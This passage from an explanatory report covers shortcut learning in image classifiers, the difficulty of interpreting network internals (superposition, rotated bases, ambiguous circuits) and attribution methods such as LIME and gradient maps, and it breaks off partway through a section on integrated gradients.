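A network with a good shortcut often learns the intended concept too, although the digit experiment suggests otherwise. The best evidence involves Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that has become a standard test for shortcuts. Each picture shows a bird cut from one photo collection and pasted onto a background from another. The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background, water or land. The background doesn't match the bird in 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 5%, the same share of exceptions as in the husky example.

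Researchers usually score a classifier on Waterbirds by its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a ResNet-50 network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds in the normal way. Its average accuracy was 98.1% (weighting the groups by their size in the training data), but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%.

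They then tried a very cheap repair:

1. Train the network on all the training data as usual.
2. Throw away the last layer, the one with the class scores, and keep every other weight fixed.
3. Take a small set of pictures in which all four combinations are equally common, and record the activations that the fixed layers produce for them.
4. Fit a logistic regression from those activations to the class, and use it as the new last layer.

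Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, and the average fell to 94.2%. The new regression can only reweight what the fixed layers compute, so those layers must already have represented the birds well. The 2016 wolf classifier was also a logistic regression on fixed activations, but the activations here come from the end of the network, where something like a bird is represented.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test pictures, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 94% on pictures of birds against uniform grey.

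Low worst-group accuracy suggests that a network has learned a shortcut, but doesn't prove it. In that experiment, a network trained only on birds against grey, which never saw a correlation between bird and background, scored 75.2% on the normal pictures. The network trained with the usual 95% correlation did about as badly, at 73.8%. The first network can't have learned the shortcut from its training pictures, so it was presumably unused to cluttered backgrounds.

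A new last layer could not fully recover the vehicle when the digit-and-vehicle training images had no exceptions. It did recover the complex feature when exceptions made up 1% of the data. It also did so without exceptions when the lower half of the image was another digit or a piece of clothing, although the original network had misclassified every image in its worst group of mismatched images. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who had looked at outputs, because a network's activations can represent a feature that doesn't affect its output.

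The repair also needs a balanced set of pictures. People can assemble one only after deciding that the background is the problem, so the repair works for shortcuts they already know about.

Finding the intended concept inside a network is weak evidence that the output follows it. The wolf regression has a positive weight on the animal but still calls a husky in snow a wolf. Finding an unintended concept is also weak evidence that the output relies heavily on it. Retraining the last layer leaves all the earlier activations unchanged, so a direction for "water in the background" may still be there in a classifier that no longer relies on it much.

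A feature's importance depends on how much it contributes to the output over the range of photos the classifier will see. Weights alone can mislead, since the weights in the regression differ by a factor of two and the contributions by a factor of four. Kirichenko and colleagues found that real networks can behave surprisingly like this regression. On the Waterbirds dataset, the scores for a composite picture were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

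### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Someone arranged the correlations in all of these experiments, but ordinary data collection also produces shortcuts. The largest survey of them in this report is the ImageNet search by Neuhaus and colleagues, which found the hummingbird feeders. They confirmed 322 shortcut features across 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One is graffiti, which produces the label "freight car". Of the 625 photos that ranked highest for the graffiti feature, 179 contained no freight car but still got that label from all four classifiers tested. Eucalyptus leaves produce the label "koala" in the same way.

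Jets of water appear in training photos of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, and the classifiers label many fountains as fireboats. Because fountains are also an ImageNet class, this mistake lowers ordinary held-out accuracy, so a builder could notice it there. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the mistakes with graffiti and bird feeders.

The count of 233 classes depends heavily on the method. Neuhaus and colleagues looked at ten candidate features per class in a single network. An earlier search with looser criteria and a different network reported 630 features in 357 classes. Both searches could find only shortcuts that a person can recognise in a picture.

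In a well-known case from 2018, a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays did badly at new hospitals. Neuhaus and colleagues say this was because it had learned to identify the hospital an image came from. Kirichenko and colleagues add that it did so using hospital-specific metal tokens that appear in the scans.

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured shortcuts in three datasets that already contained the correlation. The table compares normal training with their method of retraining the last layer.

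| Task | Shortcut | Average accuracy, normal training | Worst group, normal training | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this celebrity blond? | Gender | 95.3% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Does one sentence contradict, follow from or leave open another? | Words such as "no" and "never" | 82.8% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Is this online comment toxic? | Mentions of groups such as Muslims or women | 92.1% | 55.6% | 70.1% |

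Only 1% of the celebrity photos show blond men, so a classifier can be wrong about most of them and still have high average accuracy. Retraining the layer helped much less on the two text tasks. Those networks may have represented the intended concept less well, or the groups may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

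### Shortcuts in current networks

Some newer networks seem to avoid the background shortcut in Waterbirds. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) wanted to use Waterbirds as a test with three widely used networks, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. They dropped the test because simple classifiers fitted to the networks' activations "for some reason" didn't seem to pick up the shortcut. They mention this in an appendix, without figures or an explanation.

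The regression suggests a possible explanation. If a network has already learned to represent birds very strongly, the bird may be the cue with the value 2 and the background the cue with the value 1. Training would then put the larger weight on the bird, and the network would classify a waterbird on land correctly. This is a guess, but it would fit the grey-background results, where even an older network recognised the birds well.

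Waterbirds was also getting easy by 2023. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) noted that an existing training method already had a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on it, and generated *Spawrious*, a harder replacement made up of 152,064 pictures of dogs. In the hardest version, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis only on mountains and in deserts. The test pictures swap the two pairs of backgrounds. Guessing among the four breeds would give 25% accuracy. ResNet-18 with normal training got 47%, and none of the methods they tried reached 70%, even with the larger ResNet-50. Those networks are older than DINOv2, so the result is weak evidence of how DINOv2 would do, but it shows that a good score on Waterbirds needn't carry over to other backgrounds.

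How a network was trained seems to matter as much as its design. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that cut a photo into 196 patches. The researchers removed one patch at a time, recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell, and compared patches inside a box drawn around the object with patches outside it. Networks with the same architecture but different training differed substantially in how much they relied on the outside patches. For some ImageNet classes, several networks relied strongly on outside patches in many photos, and watermarks were one common cause. The box only roughly isolates the intended concept, because it also contains some of the background around the object.

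Larger training collections help with some shortcuts. Neuhaus and colleagues score networks on their resistance to shortcuts, where 1 means immune. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 after training on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when it had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much bigger collection. Bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, so training on it penalises a network for calling a feeder a hummingbird. Still larger collections brought no further improvement.

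But the same bigger collection appears to make another kind of shortcut worse. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that a camera or file format leaves in the pixels, such as JPEG compression. These traces correlate with what is in the photo. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of building plots. A simple classifier can identify such details, including the make of the camera, from the activations of many networks with accuracy well above chance. The correlation between JPEG settings and class is weak in ImageNet (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1) and somewhat stronger in ImageNet-21k (0.067), and networks trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to the traces.

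That comparison alone would be weak evidence, since the two groups of networks differed in other small ways. Stojnić and colleagues therefore created the correlation themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and recompressed a chosen share of the photos with their class's setting. With no correlation, a classifier could hardly guess the setting from the trained network's activations. As the correlation rose, its guesses became more accurate, and the setting interfered more with recognising what was in the photo. At high correlations, the network also got worse at classifying the unaltered photos. The networks also became more sensitive to traces that nobody had manipulated, such as resizing and the make of the camera.

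Randomly blurring training photos, changing their colours and converting them to grey greatly reduced sensitivity to camera traces. DINOv2's training includes all three, and earlier work found it among the least sensitive networks. The two 2026 results are therefore compatible, because a network can be unusually resistant to both backgrounds and camera traces, perhaps partly because of how its builders altered the training photos. A tester who suspects snow can look for huskies in snow, but differences in JPEG compression are usually invisible, so nobody would think to collect the exceptions by looking at the photos.

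## Why the variables inside a network are hard to read

A tester who could read a network's internal variables might discover a shortcut that looking at photos would never suggest, such as a JPEG setting. But the researchers who found JPEG settings in networks' activations were already looking for them. Someone who inspects a network without a guess about what it has learned sees a long list of numbers, with no indication of which ones belong together or what they mean.

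### Weights as instructions, activations as memory

Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares reading a network's variables to working out what a compiled program does. Compiling turns a programmer's code into machine instructions and usually discards the variable names. In this comparison, the weights are the instructions, the architecture is the processor that runs them, and the activations are the memory. A variable in the program corresponds to a unit or a direction in the network.

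An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight of 0.8 between two units means that the first raises the second, but this is only informative if the reader knows what both units respond to. Before asking what a variable means, the reader also has to find out where it begins and ends. A program's memory is one long row of bytes, and four neighbouring bytes can hold one large number or four letters. In a network, the reader has to find out which weighted combinations of units work as single quantities.

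Olah begins his argument for looking for variables with the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the number of possible inputs as each input gets more numbers. If each of the 150,528 colour values in an Inception input photo can take 256 levels, the number of possible photos has more than 360,000 digits, so nobody can learn what a classifier does by trying them all. Considering only realistic photos still leaves too many, because almost any object can enter a realistic photo from any side. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying tiny networks, or by studying one photo and its close variations. Programmers can avoid it by reading a program's code, which is a finite description of what the program does with every input. A network's weights are also such a description, but people can understand it only if the activations split into parts that make sense separately.

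This is a good argument that separate variables would be useful, but it doesn't show that a trained network has any. People write programs with variables in mind, while gradient descent only lowers a loss. Olah explicitly assumes that independent features exist.

He also finds it surprisingly hard to define "feature". If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", and he wants a definition that distinguishes them. A definition limited to properties people can put into words would exclude anything a network has learned that people haven't. He prefers to define features as the independent parts a representation can be split into, or perhaps as whatever would get its own unit in a network with enough units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use a version of the last definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* and admit that it is slightly circular. Applying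 it to the wolf classifier would be laborious, because deciding between "snow" and "snow or sand" would require training larger and larger networks until one of the two reliably got its own unit.

### Rotating the activations

The obvious place to look for variables is in single units, but a line of algebra shows that units need not mean anything. Let h be the list of activations in a layer and W the weights by which the next layer multiplies them. Let Q be a rotation, which turns the list h as a whole without changing lengths or angles, and Qᵀ the rotation that undoes it. Then

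(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh

The next layer gets the same result from the rotated activations Qh with the adjusted weights WQᵀ as from h with W. If the layer that produces h is purely linear, its weights can also be multiplied by Q, and the result is an ordinary network with different units and the same output for every photo.

Suppose one unit holds s, which is 1 if there is snow, and another holds e, which is 1 if there are pointed ears. The next layer computes 2s + e. If we rotate the two values by 45 degrees, the first unit holds 0.71(s + e) and the second holds 0.71(e − s). With weights of 2.12 and −0.71, the next layer still computes 2s + e, but neither unit detects snow alone or ears alone.

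The 2016 wolf classifier was a logistic regression that took a network's activations as inputs. If someone had rotated those activations before training, plain gradient descent starting from zero weights would have produced a classifier with exactly the same outputs. The classifier's reliance on snow is therefore not evidence that any single activation represented snow.

Most layers are not purely linear, because their units set negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the sums before ReLU can give a different result from rotating them afterward. If two units have the sums 1 and −1, ReLU leaves 1 and 0. If the sums are first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, they become 0 and −1.41, and ReLU leaves 0 and 0. ReLU can cut off a feature at zero without disturbing other features if it lies along a single unit, which is harder if the feature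 is spread over many units. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes the directions of single units special. Elhage and colleagues say this encourages features to line up with units, but they stress that features often don't.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual units match visual concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They counted how many different concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an older image network that they had trained to recognise places. Then they rotated the activations at random and counted again. The number of concepts fell by 80%, although a next layer could undo the rotation and classify just as well. Smaller rotations produced smaller falls. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*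 (2017), found a significant drop in two further versions of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet.

Earlier work had reported no such difference between single units and random combinations of units. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the inputs that activated a direction most strongly and found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained units, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). This may be because people are good at finding a theme in a handful of examples. Bau and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts and a fixed threshold, so their count is probably the better evidence for image networks. But a fifth of their concepts still matched a unit after a random rotation, so a match doesn't prove that the unit is special.

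A unit can also stand out for reasons unrelated to meaning. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the layers pass information through a shared list of activations called the residual stream. They read from it and write to it through linear maps, so its individual positions should have no special role. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that they could rotate a trained model with almost no effect on its loss. Yet in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 positions had extremely large values.

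When they built fixed rotations into the model before training, it performed just as well, and the pattern disappeared from the residual stream. They provisionally attribute the pattern to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the step for each weight separately. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* gives a thought experiment in which a network's weights are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Ordinary gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. If Adam is the cause, anyone looking for meaning in those large values would be studying a side effect of the training algorithm.

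### Units that respond to several things

One unit in Inception responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one unit responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Units like these, which researchers call polysemantic, make a network harder to read and to test. If a unit responds to snow and to white vans, ablating it disturbs the response to both, and a tester who has looked only at photos of snow will misjudge what the ablation removed.

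Even a network with enough units for all its features can have units that respond to several of them. The network may represent the features along rotated directions, as in the example with snow and ears. Or two features may end up on the same unit by chance. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks in which every feature could have had its own unit. The random starting weights sometimes put several features on one unit, and noise or a penalty that favours few active units then kept them there.

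The third cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable, but *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic units don't prove superposition. If superposition were the cause, a bigger network would have more room to give features separate units, whereas a rotation could occur in a network of any size. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

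### Three features in two units

Two units are enough to show how superposition works. Suppose they have to store three features, snow, pointed ears and a collar, each either present (1) or absent (0). The network gives each feature a direction, and the three directions point 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

- snow: (1, 0)
- ears: (−0.5, 0.87)
- collar: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions of all features present. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. For ears, the result is −0.5 times the first unit's activation plus 0.87 times the second's.

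| Present in the photo | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Snow reading | Ears reading | Collar reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ears | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Collar | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Snow and ears | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Snow and collar | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ears and collar | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
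| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A photo with only snow gives a reading of 1 on the snow direction and −0.5 on the other two. The unwanted −0.5 readings are called interference. If the next layer applies ReLU, the negative readings become zero, so any photo with just one feature is read perfectly. When a photo has both snow and ears, the readings for snow and ears each drop to 0.5. When it has all three features, their directions cancel out, and no readout can distinguish the photo from one with none of the features.

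The single units are much less informative. Unit 1 is negative for ears or a collar and zero when snow, ears and a collar are all present, but it looks like a clean snow detector because it is positive only when there is snow. Unit 2 is positive for ears, negative for a collar, and zero when both or neither are present. Someone who looked only at the photos with the highest values for unit 2 would call it an ear detector and miss its response to collars.

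Ablation doesn't separate the features cleanly either. The snow direction coincides with unit 1, so setting that unit to zero removes exactly what the snow direction carries. But in a photo with only ears, this also lowers the ears reading from 1 to 0.75. If the classifier's output changed after the ablation, part of the change could come from the lower ears reading.

Sharing units reduces error when the features are rare. Suppose each feature is present in a share p of the photos, independently of the others. If snow and ears each had their own unit, there would be none for the collar. The best fixed estimate for the collar would be p, with an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle with ReLU makes errors only when features coincide. When two features are present, the squared error is 0.25 for each of them, and when all three are present, it is 1 for each. The average total error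 over the three readings is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature appears in 5% of photos, this is 0.0039, about a twelfth of the 0.0475 from using the fixed estimate. The two methods have equal error when each feature appears in a third of photos, and the triangle is worse when the features are more common than that.

Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements by itself. Their small networks compressed a list of features into fewer units and then reconstructed it, applying a ReLU at the end. When a network had two units and five features of varying importance, all of them always present, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five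 in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had units, because the harm from interference always outweighed the benefit of storing more. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

In a layer with 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of units. A large layer can therefore represent many features with little interference between them, but a reader has many more directions to search.

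A network can merge features that occur together into a single variable. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two units on six features in three pairs, where the two features of a pair were always present or absent together. When the features were rare, all six kept separate directions. When they were common, each pair merged into one direction that represented the sum of the two. A network with too few units for all its features, trained on photos in which wolves always stand in snow, might similarly end up with one direction for "wolf and snow" and no separate variable for either. The experiment used much simpler data than real photos, but it shows that a network doesn't have to store a shortcut separately from the intended concept.

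### Features that are curved, nameless or unused

Each feature described so far is a single quantity along one direction, but some properties don't fit on a line. The days of the week run in a circle, and placing them along one direction would put Sunday as far as possible from Monday. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found that language models represent days, months and years in two-dimensional circles. Replacing the activations in those two dimensions changed the models' answers on two simple tasks, so the models did use them. But the circle may not be the basic unit, because Shi and colleagues note that several correlated one-dimensional features, compressed into a layer, can also form a circle. They also mention a curve that another language model used for counting, which a search for single directions would split into pieces.

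Other variables may have no name. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described, and a reader who found the right direction would see only that certain proteins activate it. In an image network, the direction for a JPEG setting would be similarly hard to identify for anyone who didn't think of checking the files. The photos that activate it most would have nothing visible in common, so the reader would probably dismiss it as noise.

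As the experiments with retrained last layers showed, a network can also represent a feature that its output ignores. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case, proved by Hänni and colleagues (2024). If a list of yes-or-no features, few of them present at once, passes through a suitable wide layer with random, untrained weights, a readout that uses those weights can tell, for every pair of features, whether both are present. The readout could therefore detect "snow and a collar" from a layer that had never learned anything about either. Even after training, a unit that detects something may contribute little. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found single units in language models that detect French text. Shi and colleagues report that ablating one such unit raised the loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

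A tester can also make the opposite mistake. If two rare features share a single unit, one as +1 and the other as −1, a readout with ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear readout explains only half the variation in each, however rare they are. A tester who used a linear readout might conclude that the network barely represents snow, even though the next layer can easily recover it. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, from the lowest, that some readout does better than guessing, to the highest, that an account of the network correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

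### Many explanations of the same network

Even complete access to a very small network may not be enough to determine what its variables are. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test them. One network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two versions produce the same outputs but use different intermediate variables.

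The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every correct answer when everything else is deleted. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000.

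They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that could hold the intermediate variables. A match counted only if setting the units to a different value changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 different places.

Some of this abundance is probably less serious than it sounds, since a circuit with one superfluous connection presumably counts as a separate circuit. But two different algorithms passing a strict causal test is a real conflict, and choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve it. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. Large networks have more units and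 are also trained on more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect is stronger in them. In a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The choice of ablation method can change a test's result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares two kinds of ablation, setting units to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same units. This can happen if, for example, a unit holds about 3 for every photo. Swapping in its value from another photo changes almost nothing, while setting it to zero gives the next layer a number it never received in training.

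Sparse autoencoders, the most common attempt to undo superposition, try to split activations into a larger number of rarely active features. Theory offers some guarantees for this approach, but under conditions that are hard to check. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best possible solution recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues found in 2026 that the training objective can have several solutions that fit equally well. Other 2025 work proves that a modified method does recover the features if the activations were generated in a particular way, but nobody knows whether a real network's activations were.

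The wolf photos show why a good fit can't be enough to choose between decompositions. If every activation in the data contains equal amounts of a wolf direction and a snow direction, one decomposition has two features, both present in the same half of the photos, and another has a single "wolf in snow" feature along the sum of the two directions. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, and the second is sparser.

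Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. If people only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. That seems right for a tester who already suspects that the classifier detects snow, since any explanation that correctly predicts the label of a husky in snow will do. It is less reassuring for someone looking for an unknown shortcut, because two equally good explanations may differ in whether they contain a snow variable.

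### Are directions the right variables?

Many interpretability researchers accept superposition as a working assumption. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it a widely accepted explanation of polysemantic units, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes trained networks as compressed simulations of larger, sparser ones. Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural format for features because a unit computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a direction in a single step. They also cite a well-known result with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen".

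The evidence for superposition in trained networks is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found that adding the activations of three units in a language model almost perfectly separated one compound word from other word pairs, although each unit also responded to unrelated phrases. They took this as a sign of superposition but did not try to show that the layer held more features than units, and Shi and colleagues point out that combinations of finer features could produce the same pattern.

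Some researchers doubt that single units are as unreadable as the theory implies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* cites an essay in which the company Goodfire argues that many individual units are already interpretable. It also cites work by Arora and colleagues, who traced how a language model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of units that held the intermediate steps, and changing those units changed the answer.

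Researchers have recently disputed whether networks also *compute* in superposition, which would be harder than storing features in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had mixed the inputs into one another's targets. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

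Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the unmixed task. With the usual squared error, it again handled only half the inputs. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, which weights large mistakes much more heavily, it handled all 100. The network used five to seven units for each input, and each unit handled ten to twelve inputs. Whether a network shares units between inputs can therefore depend on the loss, so a result from one kind of training is weak evidence about a classifier trained another way.

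Part of the disagreement is over whether every feature is a direction or only some are. Features that form circles and curves are evidence against the stronger claim, and the weaker one has much better support. To identify a snow detector from its internal variables, a tester only needs snow to be a direction, but that direction must be separate from the network's representation of the wolf.

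## Explaining a prediction by the parts of the image that drive it

A tester can learn something about a shortcut without reading internal variables by covering part of a photo and checking whether the output changes. Attribution methods quantify this idea by giving each part of an input a score, called an attribution, for how much that part contributed to the output. An attribution's faithfulness is how well it matches what the classifier computes, whether or not it looks plausible.

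LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues showed to their 27 students, scores patches of a photo. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Local" means that LIME explains one prediction at a time. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a neural network, a set of decision trees or any other model that turns an input into a probability.

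### How LIME works

To explain the probability of "wolf" for a photo x, LIME goes through five steps:

1. Cut the photo into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies. For each one, keep a random selection of patches and grey out the rest. A list z′ records a 1 for each patch kept and a 0 for each patch greyed out.
3. Run the classifier f on every copy z and record the probability of "wolf".
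4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original photo.
5. Fit a linear model g that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, using at most K patches.

The weights in g are the explanation. A large positive weight marks a patch that pushes the output towards "wolf". Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

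The sum runs over the altered copies, so L is the squared error of the linear model, with close copies counting more. The kernel πₓ sets how much more:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ counts 0.37 times as much as the original photo, and a copy at distance 2σ counts 0.02 times as much.

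The term Ω keeps the explanation short, because a reader can't take in hundreds of weights. It is zero if g uses at most K patches and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of K patches would take too long, so LIME first picks K patches with Lasso, a regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 and explained Inception's three most probable classes for a photo of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" the highest probability, 0.32, and LIME marked the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Each explanation took about ten minutes in 2016. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. With 50 superpixels there are about a million billion possible copies, so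 the fit uses only a tiny sample of them.

### Two patches, and two patches of snow

Suppose a photo has only two superpixels, the snow and the wolf's face. The table compares the classifier's outputs with the linear model 0.15 + 0.70 × snow + 0.05 × face.

| Patches visible | Probability of "wolf" | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Snow and face | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Face only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Snow only | 0.85 | 0.85 |
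| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The linear model fits all four outputs exactly, so the kernel does not change the fit. Snow has fourteen times the weight of the face, and this photo's label depends on the snow. With K = 1 and equally weighted copies, LIME would drop the face, keep a weight of 0.70 for snow and raise the intercept to 0.175.

Now suppose the two superpixels are both snow, one on each side of the wolf, and either is enough. The classifier outputs 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if neither is. No linear model can reproduce this. If all four copies count equally, the best fit has an intercept of 0.3 and a weight of 0.4 for each patch:

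| Patches visible | Probability of "wolf" | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Left only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Right only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model predicts a probability of 1.1 for the whole photo, which is impossible. It also predicts that removing one patch lowers the output by 0.4, when the output doesn't change. A reader who concluded that snow matters would still be right, because removing both patches lowers the output by 0.8.

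A narrower kernel makes this worse. If the copy without snow counts a tenth as much as the other three, each weight falls to about 0.12, and both approach zero as that copy's influence shrinks further. Near-zero weights correctly describe what happens when one patch disappears, but they hide the classifier's reliance on snow. This problem is likely with wolf photos because snow usually fills many superpixels.

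Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation can't be faithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the photo. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model accounts for. In the example with two snow patches, R² is 0.67. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) likewise treats LIME's weights as meaningful only if the linear model approximates the network's predictions.

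Real fits can be much poorer. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explained a classifier of scanned documents, using two common algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, to cut the images into superpixels. Average R² was 0.39 with quickshift and 0.22 with SLIC, so most of the variation was unexplained. Although the fit was worse with SLIC, repeated runs agreed more on the ranking of patches, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.43 for quickshift. Photos may well suit LIME better than documents, which are mostly text on white paper, but a tester should check the fit before relying on the weights.

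### Words that a classifier really used

The wolf paper also tests LIME on text, and this test is better evidence for the method than the wolf photos. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to sort reviews of books and DVDs into positive and negative. They restricted each classifier to at most ten words per prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME, also limited to ten words per explanation (K = 10), recovered over 90% of them for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. The test is favourable to LIME, since text is already divided into words and only a few could matter, but it compares the explanation with what the classifier used instead of with what people find plausible.

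LIME also exposed shortcuts in the religious-text classifier that did badly on new web pages. The explanations gave weight to "Host" and "Re" as well as "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues then asked paid online workers without training in machine learning to mark words in these explanations for deletion, and retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, which took a worker 11 minutes in total, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. No comparison group deleted words without seeing explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the workers' common sense about the words.

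### Gradients, baselines and Shapley values

Gradient maps measure the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, whereas LIME greys out whole patches. The gradient for a pixel is the change in the class score per unit of change in that pixel. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels, using the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes scoring each pixel in a colour photo by the largest absolute gradient among its three colour values. Gradient maps are far quicker to compute than LIME explanations, but the tester needs access to the network's weights.

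A feature that matters a lot can have a gradient close to zero. The regression that put a weight of 1 on the animal and 2 on the snow gives a probability of 0.993 for a wolf in snow. The gradient of that probability is only 0.013 for the snow cue and 0.007 for the animal, because the output has levelled off near 1 and a tiny change in either cue has almost no effect. Yet replacing the snow with grass would lower the probability to 0.05.

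Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moving in a straight line to the photo x. It adds up the gradients along the way:

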